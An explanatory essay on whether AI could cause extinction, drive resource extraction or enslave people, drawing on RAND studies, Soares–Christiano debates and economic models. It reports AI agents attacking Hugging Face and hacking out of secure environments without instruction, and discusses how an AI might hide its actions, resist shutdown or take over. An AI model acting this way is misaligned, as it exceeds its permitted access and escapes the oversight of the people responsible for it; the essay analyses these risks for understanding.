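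Competition may have a stronger effect on what the public learns. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will look worse if it publishes them. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google did not disclose the test until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. METR acknowledges that knowing companies might stop inviting investigators in influenced how it drafted and redacted its own report, though it stands by its conclusions.

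## Could AI cause human extinction or collapse?

Some people who warn of doom from AI mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, as Axios notes. Either would come at the end of a long series of events. Sienicki and Sienicki break that series into steps and argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is about the strongest real case so far, and it supports some steps much better than others:

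| Step towards extinction or collapse | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI acts dangerously, or someone uses it to do harm | Agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack |
| This has serious effects in the real world | They copied four private collections of code |
| The effects spread widely | They reached 41 of the company's servers |
| Attempts to stop it fail | OpenAI did not act on warnings for weeks, but eventually shut the model down |
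| A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows | Nothing of the kind |
| The survivors cannot recover | Nothing of the kind |

Whether people can stop a dangerous AI depends partly on how soon they recognise it. In a RAND exercise, participants played advisers to the US president after a cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's computer networks. OpenAI took about as long to connect the July attack with its own agents.

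Splitting a disaster into steps can make it look less likely than it is. If each of five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would have about a 3% chance of happening. But the odds for each step must assume that the earlier ones have happened. Someone might give humanity a 90% chance of recovering from an ordinary disaster, but an AI that had defeated every attempt to stop it could probably obstruct the recovery too. There are also several routes to catastrophe, and blocking one leaves the others open.

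### Speeding up war, disease and sabotage

AI could contribute to mass death without having goals of its own, by making it quicker or easier for people to harm one another in ways they already do. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, call uncontrolled global war one of the oldest scenarios of total disaster. A report by the Center on Long-Term Risk gives three ways in which AI could cause such a war or make it worse. Faster weapons development could convince rival powers that whoever falls behind will lose everything. AI could help to invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems could also miscalculate and escalate a conflict that nobody wanted.

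Something close to that last danger has already happened. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. An army that automated his job to save a few minutes would lose the human judgment that caught the error.

The evidence about disease is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Early studies of whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. In a more recent study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did. Researchers can't legally or safely have people make a biological weapon, so they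 use harmless substitute tasks. A person who succeeds at those may still be unable to get the materials or do the laboratory work.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice. Specialised biological software has much less protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. These tools can also speed up vaccine work and help detect outbreaks, so their net effect on the danger is uncertain.

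AI's help with cyberattacks is much better documented. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that nobody had reported an AI carrying out a whole real-world attack by itself. That was out of date by August, when Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks wrote in *AISN #79* (2026) that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Their *AISN #77* (2026) reports that worry about hacking also led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

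Breaking into a software company is still a long way from shutting down a country's power and water for months, which could kill a great many people. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar conclusion about safeguards in general. Its *Preliminary Report* adds that governments need evidence to make good rules, but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it.

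These findings support the fear of a large catastrophe but provide little evidence about extinction. Most people who start wars or attack power grids want to survive, and even those who don't would struggle to reach everyone else.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, looked for a way AI could cause human extinction. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). Their hypothesis, which they tried to disprove, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

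They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to irradiate all the farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter, though such a war could kill billions.

The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of today's eight billion, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The researchers thought engineered disease could in principle come close to that death rate. But some communities would isolate themselves, and to finish the extinction the AI would have to reach them after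 the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. The researchers could not say how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

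In their view, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Operating without people looks hardest today, because it would require machines that can do the physical work. Vermeer and Emily Lathrop, who also worked on the extinction study, returned to the subject with two other researchers in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), which deals with robotics and frontier AI advancing together.

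The study also concedes that an AI could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Its main weakness is that it assumes people still run the world when the AI attacks. Conquerors usually win by making resistance hopeless rather than by killing everyone, and an AI could do the same. Once in control, it would no longer need to hide or hurry, and it could build machines to replace its human workers before it harmed them. It might even cause extinction without aiming to, if its industries ruined the environment.

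Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a poor reason on its own, since someone who wants the benefits may still prefer to wait for them if the risk is high enough. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance. These would help people survive many disasters, but they would do little against an AI that had already taken control.

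### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people would still destroy them, partly because it could use the same resources. Living things contain energy that an AI in a hurry to expand into space could use to start sooner. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

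One objection is that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the sun, so the AI could leave people alone and look elsewhere. Soares replies that it could take both, as long as harvesting the biosphere yielded more energy than it used. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to capture all its light.

His other reason is that people, having built one superintelligence, could build another that might be strong enough to challenge the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. He also doubts that people could save themselves by offering to trade.

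### How little it might cost to spare them

Christiano replied in the comments that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which would also set it back very little in the long run.

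A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, and on honouring gods that most people don't believe in. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh what an AI could gain by killing them, and a very slight preference for killing them would be just as decisive. Christiano therefore thinks the dispute should be about whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount, a question Soares's post hardly discusses.

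Another commenter argued similarly that an AI could keep people alive and still prevent them from building a rival, because several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Christiano gave several reasons to expect deaths, and considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely. A few days' delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but it could make an AI with rivals lose a war, and the resources that people live on might help it win. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people while taking over because it had no safer way to control them. Finally, an AI might have particular plans for the Earth or simply dislike people.

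Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and admitted he had not thought much about the details. He expected one AI to pull ahead too quickly for long wars over resources to break out. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but feared it would then replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them.

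Christiano has the stronger argument about how much an AI would give up by sparing people. Complete indifference is a strong assumption about systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Soares's points about energy and rivals matter little if an AI would give up so little. But this holds only for an AI that is secure. Grace's arguments gave reason to think that many AI systems might protect people by keeping one another in check, whereas Christiano thinks a conflict among them is the most likely reason everyone would die.

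In the same discussion, Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, very roughly estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest. Together, these put the chance of extinction at one in three. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%, which would put extinction at about 13% if the second figure stayed the same. These estimates assume a successful takeover and do not include the chance of one happening.

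An AI could spare people but leave them permanently disempowered. One commenter still objected to predictions of certain death, arguing that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

### How much more extinction requires

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the Second World War killed more. AI would only have to make such catastrophes more likely on balance. Several kinds of misuse or failure could do that, and most would not require a superintelligence. The argument that AI could cause a large catastrophe is therefore fairly strong, although it is still unclear how much AI will help defenders.

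A collapse would be permanent only if something kept people from rebuilding. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in about five years, yet governments, towns and universities survived, and the population recovered within roughly two centuries. A modern society depends on more complicated supply chains and might recover more slowly. Wars and epidemics eventually end, but a hostile AI that outlasted the disaster could keep preventing recovery.

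The case for extinction depends almost entirely on an AI of that kind. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require an AI with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and enough access to do damage. The summer's break-outs showed some of each, but they did not show an AI that could survive for long without its developers. In February, models still could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent the computers. People also still maintain the power stations and chip factories that AI needs.

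A person can therefore consistently believe that AI has a substantial chance of contributing to millions of deaths in the next decade and a very low chance of causing human extinction in that time. The two probabilities would be much closer if a superintelligence took control, because living spread out across the world, which makes people so hard to wipe out today, would no longer protect them.

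## How far could AI drive resource extraction?

AI uses only a small share of the world's electricity, water and metal today. The alarming forecasts are about a future economy in which robots build more robots.

### What data centres use now

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). AI's share was smaller, because data centres also run email, banking and video. But electricity use rose by 50% in data centres that specialise in AI, compared with 17% in data centres as a whole.

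Even so, data centres accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in the world's electricity use that year. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). The IEA had expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030 and now projects roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts the agency's forecast for the whole world at 33,600 TWh, which would make the data centres' share about 3%.

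Two large trends make these projections uncertain. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, and people are doing more of both.

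Data centres use an even smaller share of the world's water. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put their consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is about 0.01% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres people take each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The same report projected that data centres would need about 2% of the world's copper in 2030. Gallium, a metal used in power electronics, is an exception, because data centres could need more than 10% of the current supply. Nearly all of that supply comes from China.

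### Oil, emissions and savings

These figures leave out what customers do with AI. In 2019 ExxonMobil said it would use Microsoft's cloud computing and data analysis in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield. The company expected this to support up to 50,000 extra barrels a day by 2025, counting gas as its equivalent in oil. If all of that were oil, burning it would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. For comparison, generating electricity for all data centres emits 180 million tonnes, or 0.4% of world emissions, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

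Some of the extra oil would replace oil from elsewhere, so total emissions would rise by less than the extra oil emits. Google said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction, but Hao reported in *The Atlantic* in 2024 that Microsoft was still marketing AI to oil companies for finding and developing new reserves. A worldwide total would be hard to calculate, because oil companies don't report how much of their oil they extract because of software.

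AI could also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, nearly four times what it expected data centres to use in 2030. In *Energy and AI*, it estimated that these uses could cut energy-related emissions by about 5%. Both estimates assume that companies adopt them widely, which many have been slow to do. The agency also calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel much or all of the saving.

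### Who bears the local costs

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can use a large share of a single country's. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these will probably never go ahead, but single sites are already very large. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the biggest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had a capacity of 946 megawatts. At full power, it would use as much electricity in a year as about 800,000 American homes.

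The clearest evidence that data centres raise other people's costs comes from PJM, a power grid that serves 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion, or about $140 a person, to the cost of reserving enough generating capacity for 2025–26. The money went to the owners of power stations. In this dispute, that counts as extraction on a small scale, because people with no stake in the data centres paid for their growth.

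The IEA points out that where a grid has spare capacity, a data centre can lower electricity prices because a large, steady customer shares the fixed costs. The risk of higher bills is greatest where a utility has to build new lines and power stations for a data centre that may never use all the power it requested. Regulators can make the developer pay for that construction even if the power goes unused.

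### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes extraction on a far larger scale. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then take over the physical work, including building more robots and the factories and power stations they need. Finally, machines might build things atom by atom and copy themselves much faster than any factory could. The robot economy might at first double about once a year, while the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for growth that eventually doubles output every week.

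Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the yearly figure with a detailed calculation. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, replaces all human labour with robots and computers, and works out the fastest rate at which the system could reproduce itself. A longer version of the analysis, *The AI industrial explosion*, puts this rate at 0.788 a year if factories run for most of the day and night. The doubling time is therefore:

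ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or between 10 and 11 months

Growth could be this fast because the economy would no longer run out of workers. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots could staff them, the owners could reinvest far more. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, and factories ran only as much as they do now, the economy would still double in just over two years. If the owners reinvested only half of their output, it would double every 20 months.

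This is the speed of an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, energy and construction. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double even once AGI exists, because it currently makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them.

### What might slow the robots down

Poorer ores would slow this growth only slightly. They would double or triple the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc, but mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder estimates that the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to about 0.77. Oil is a more serious constraint, since building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the reserves. An economy that switched to solar and nuclear power would take closer to two years to double.

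Binder's readers named other bottlenecks. One thought production of the most advanced computer chips would be hard to increase much, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total equipment to matter much. This reply is strong for an economy designed for fast growth but weaker for the next few years, because a shortage of one inexpensive part can delay everything that needs it. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists delays of two to six years for items such as gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Another reader calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would presumably use much less of both long before costs rose that far.

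A different objection is that nobody would want so many goods. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that governments could compete in an arms race, which has no natural limit. That would make the growth possible, but the forecast would then depend on politics rather than ordinary demand.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) objects that producing knowledge takes a lot of resources and brings diminishing returns. This challenges forecasts that rely on many new inventions, but Binder's calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do all human work.

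The main disagreement is whether such AI will exist soon. The IEA's estimate of a 1–4% rise in energy demand comes from a model in which AI makes people more productive at particular tasks. Binder assumes that AI replaces people at all or nearly all tasks. If one task in 20 still needed a person, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short again. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks 12 signs of explosive growth and, as of July 2026, had found no decisive evidence of it.

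### How soon the heat would become dangerous

If the explosion did happen, waste heat would eventually limit it, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 EJ a year, an average of 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 121,000 trillion watts. That is about 6,000 times as much as people use, so energy use would have to double about 12.6 times for people to release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so this would take about 440 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 13 years.

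The damage would begin much earlier. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

Warming = *T* × [(1 + *h*)^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T* is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and *h* is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The power of one quarter appears because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The formula leaves out feedbacks and gives the following results for heat from sources such as nuclear power and fossil fuels:

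| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 5.9 | 210 | 6 |
| 9% | 6 °C | 9.0 | 320 | 9 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.1 | 350 | 10 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.1 | 420 | 12 |
| 100% | 54 °C | 12.6 | 440 | 13 |

The first figure would be 0.6 °C if calculated using 255 kelvin, the colder temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. Both figures correspond to waste heat of 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as the 2.7 that greenhouse gases from human activity now add. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, would probably more than double the warming. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. At around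 42 °C the planet could start to lose its water.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if human energy use grew by 15% a year. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before that. But the calculation applies the recent growth rate of data centres, 15%, to all human energy use. Data centres growing at that rate would take about 39 years to reach the world's present energy use, so the surface would not reach boiling point for more than a century. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space, though the underlying physics is sound.

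Solar power would help for a while, since the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam, it could at best cut the added heat to about 30% of the energy used. That allows fewer than two extra doublings of energy use.

Solar power also needs land. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, supplying all of today's energy would take about 2 million square kilometres. If energy use doubled three times, the farms would cover 16 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the world's cropland. Some could go in deserts or at sea, but a growing machine economy could come into conflict with people over land well before it overheated the planet.

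The arithmetic shows that fast growth in energy use on Earth would become harmful within years or decades, but it is not evidence that the growth would last that long. Nachtrieb and Smith mention that expensive electricity or more efficient computers could slow the growth. Growth could also move off the planet. SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and energy that satellites collect and use in orbit adds almost no heat to the Earth.

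### What could stop each kind of extractor

Firms and rival states already have a motive to take more land and power, so only the fear of a misaligned AI depends on a new motive.

Existing law works best against firms. Governments can refuse planning permission, limit how much water a site draws, tax pollution and make developers pay for grid connections. Property rights also oblige a firm to buy land from its owners, but they do little to protect tenants or people who buy food and electricity at market prices. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted thousands of Highland tenants to make room for more profitable sheep, and the law largely favoured the landlords. Automated firms could similarly outbid people for land and energy, particularly if wages had collapsed. People without property would need a share of the income from AI, or laws that reserved some land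 and power for them. Nobody owns the Earth's capacity to shed heat, so only a tax or a cap could protect it.

Binder doubts that such rules would hold. If one American state banned the robots, firms would build in a neighbouring state, and if the United States banned them, China might not. Even an agreement between the two countries would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. This is a strong argument against relying on local rules. However, an industrial explosion would be much harder to hide than AI research. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite, and mines and solar farms the size of countries would be even easier to see.

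Rival states are harder to restrain because they write their own property laws and can force owners to sell. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race, and whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

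Only treaties could limit this kind of extraction, and they have a mixed record. Governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, and the ban has held, but mining there would be difficult and expensive anyway. The United Nations Charter forbids conquest, yet Russia has seized part of Ukraine. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a cap on waste heat would reduce the damage even if only some countries kept to it. But each country would be tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, as has happened with climate change.

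Law would be least useful against a misaligned AI. AI systems generally cannot own property, so a weak one would need people or companies to hold land and sign contracts for it. Banks could refuse suspicious customers, and courts could freeze assets. These measures would not stop an AI that no longer had to obey courts. One of Binder's readers compared people facing such an AI to native animals on a planet where someone is building automated factories. If the animals live on top of something useful, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

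Whether the AI would choose to trade depends partly on how much it cared about people, which Soares and Christiano disagreed about. The heat calculation makes this question more urgent, because even an AI that left people alone would ruin their climate if it kept expanding on Earth. To avoid this, it would have to limit its energy use or move its industry into space. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would have about six years to do so before its waste heat was comparable to the present greenhouse effect of human emissions.

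## Would AI or its owners enslave people?

If machines take over most work, coerced labour should become rarer, and it should become easier to force people into lasting obedience. These two changes probably won't happen at the same speed.

### Why anyone forces people to work

Coerced labour still exists on a large scale. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) cites an earlier estimate of 12.3 million people, about two-thirds of whom worked for private employers in industries such as farming, mining and domestic service. States forced another fifth to work, mostly in the military.

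In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar traced both institutions to a shortage of labour. His main example was Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government needed large armies and could not pay for them out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russia had plenty of land and was conquering more, so peasants could leave for better soil or a richer landlord. A landlord who paid them enough to stay had little left for himself, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

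Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Scarce labour leads to slavery only if the government also sides with the landowners. In the American North, where it didn't, plentiful land led to family farms.

The same reasoning suggests when slavery should end. An owner compares the extra output from using a free worker instead of a slave with the extra cost. Suppose a free worker produces 12 and costs 9, while a slave produces 8 and costs 3. The owner keeps the slave, because a profit of 5 is better than a profit of 3. But if population growth pushes the free wage down to 4, a free worker yields a profit of 8, and the owner no longer has a reason to keep slaves. In Domar's account, slaves therefore become free only if wages are low enough that they stay poor.

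The Black Death is the obvious difficulty, because it made labour scarce in England after 1348 and yet serfdom declined. Domar admitted he had no good economic explanation. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts other historians' argument that the deaths left farms vacant, which gave peasants somewhere else to go.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model that allows for both effects. An employer first spends money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal costly, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what the worker could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do first. A worker who accepts succeeds with probability *a*, which rises with effort, and the employer pays only for success. Each extra unit of *g* lets the employer cut that payment by one unit, which saves *a*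 on average. The employer therefore adds guns until the cost of one more unit equals the saving:

η × χ′(*g*) = *a*

Here η reflects the general cost of coercion, which is higher if slavery is illegal, for instance, and χ′(*g*) is how steeply the cost rises with each unit of coercion. Coercion is most profitable when people work hard, because the employer then has more pay to withhold. How hard the employer makes them work depends on the gap between the value of a success and *ū*.

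Scarce labour makes crops more expensive, which encourages coercion, but it also improves workers' alternatives, which discourages it. Better alternatives could explain why serfdom declined in England. In eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as the population fell, Acemoglu and Wolitzky think higher crop prices probably mattered more.

### When a machine is cheaper than a captive

Cheap machines would lower both the value of a worker's labor to an employer and the value of the worker's best alternative. Suppose an hour's work is worth $30 to the employer and the alternative is worth $20. If early robots cut these to $20 and $5, the gap widens from $10 to $15 and coercion becomes more profitable, because desperate people are easier to coerce. Domar's reasoning implies the opposite for this period, since an employer who can hire desperate people for very little has less reason to enslave them.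 On both accounts, once robots can later do an hour's work for $1, no employer gains more than $1 from an hour of anyone's work.

Captors also have to feed their captives, a cost that Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out. If a machine does a job for $1 an hour, and feeding, housing and guarding a captive costs $2, the captor loses $1 an hour by not using the machine. AI could make guarding almost free, but if food and shelter cost $1.20, the captor still loses 20 cents an hour. A machine cost of $1 an hour is plausible. The $30,000 robot in Binder's calculation would cost about 70 cents an hour, plus electricity, if it ran around the clock for five years.

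So for ordinary production, forced labor is profitable only while machines cost more than the workers' upkeep and guarding. Forced labor could still spread for a time, because a machine that does part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Domar gives the example of Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which greatly increased the profits from slavery because it cleaned cotton quickly but people still had to pick it.

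Online fraud may be an early test of whether AI reduces the demand for forced labor. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office reported that criminal gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Chatbots can now write scam messages for a tiny fraction of what it costs to keep a captive. If that comparison is right, the gangs should soon want far fewer captives, unless they find that a person with an AI translator brings in more money than either would alone.

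A misaligned AI would have the strongest motive to coerce people when it could plan for itself but still needed them to maintain its hardware because robots couldn't. Even then, it might prefer to pay them. Coercion is common in simple, strenuous work but relatively rare in work that requires care or job-specific skills, and repairing chip-making equipment requires both. An unwilling technician could also do a great deal of damage.

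The calculation doesn't cover every motive for enslaving people. Some captors specifically want a human, as in sex trafficking, and others enjoy having power over people. Cheap robots would not remove these motives, but such motives are unlikely to lead to the enslavement of most of humanity.

### Kept, traded with or discarded

Nobody has a commercial reason to feed people who cost more than they produce. Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that a superintelligence might mine zinc better than people do but would leave the mining to them, because its computing power would be better used to design spacecraft.

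Suppose an hour of the AI's computing could produce either $1,000 worth of designs or $10 worth of zinc, and a person can produce $5 worth of zinc in an hour. The AI would need half an hour to make that much zinc, enough time to produce $500 worth of designs, so it would do better to buy the zinc from the person. But this assumes that the AI can't get more computing or machinery. If it can build a simple machine that produces the same zinc for $1, it will pay the person no more than $1, which is less than the $1.20 the person needs for food and shelter. Comparative advantage means that some trade is worthwhile at some price, but that price may be too low to live on.

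Yudkowsky and Soares cite the example of horses, which presumably kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the tractor arrived. But most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even fewer horses would have survived if people had invented artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

Unlike horses, people own property, and someone with land or shares can live without working for as long as courts can enforce property rights.

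### An AI that taxes people instead of robbing them

Thompson also considers what would happen without courts. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they own. If governments can still punish theft without unacceptable losses, it buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less, so it takes only part of what they have. If it has no rivals, it may still not take everything, because people who lose everything stop producing.

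Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people with little reason to work, and *T* what it could collect every year as a tax. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It taxes people instead of robbing them if:

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, taxing is better when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That seems right if it feels secure, but an AI that expected a rival or its developer's next model to replace it would have good reason to hurry.

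The larger problem is the assumption that *s* is smaller than *T*, so the AI earns less once it has ruined the people it robs. Suppose it could clear them off the land and install machines that produce 40 a year. Robbing people would then bring in 100 in the first year and 40 a year afterwards, while taxing them would bring in 40 every year. Robbery would be more profitable however patient the AI is. Thompson's result therefore protects people only while they meet the condition that horses failed to meet, which is to produce more than machines could with the same resources.

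In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI will deal with people only once. People produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. The AI pays if it values trade enough to wait for delivery. But his scenario doesn't allow the AI to threaten people who refuse to work, as slave owners have always done.

In his conclusion, he argues that an AI that owned people's output would be a rational slave owner, and would provide food, health care and education if these raised production. History only partly supports this. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths exceeded births for generations because planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep those they had healthy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise find that a market in slaves makes the slaves worse off. An owner's self-interest protects people who are expensive to replace, and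 an AI capable of enslaving everyone would probably soon build replacements.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, using examples from nature instead of economics. People could wipe out bees but benefit from pollination. They mostly stay away from jellyfish because avoiding them is easier than fighting them. They ignore plankton. Even predators can coexist with prey, as when Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone and catch rodents among the herd instead.

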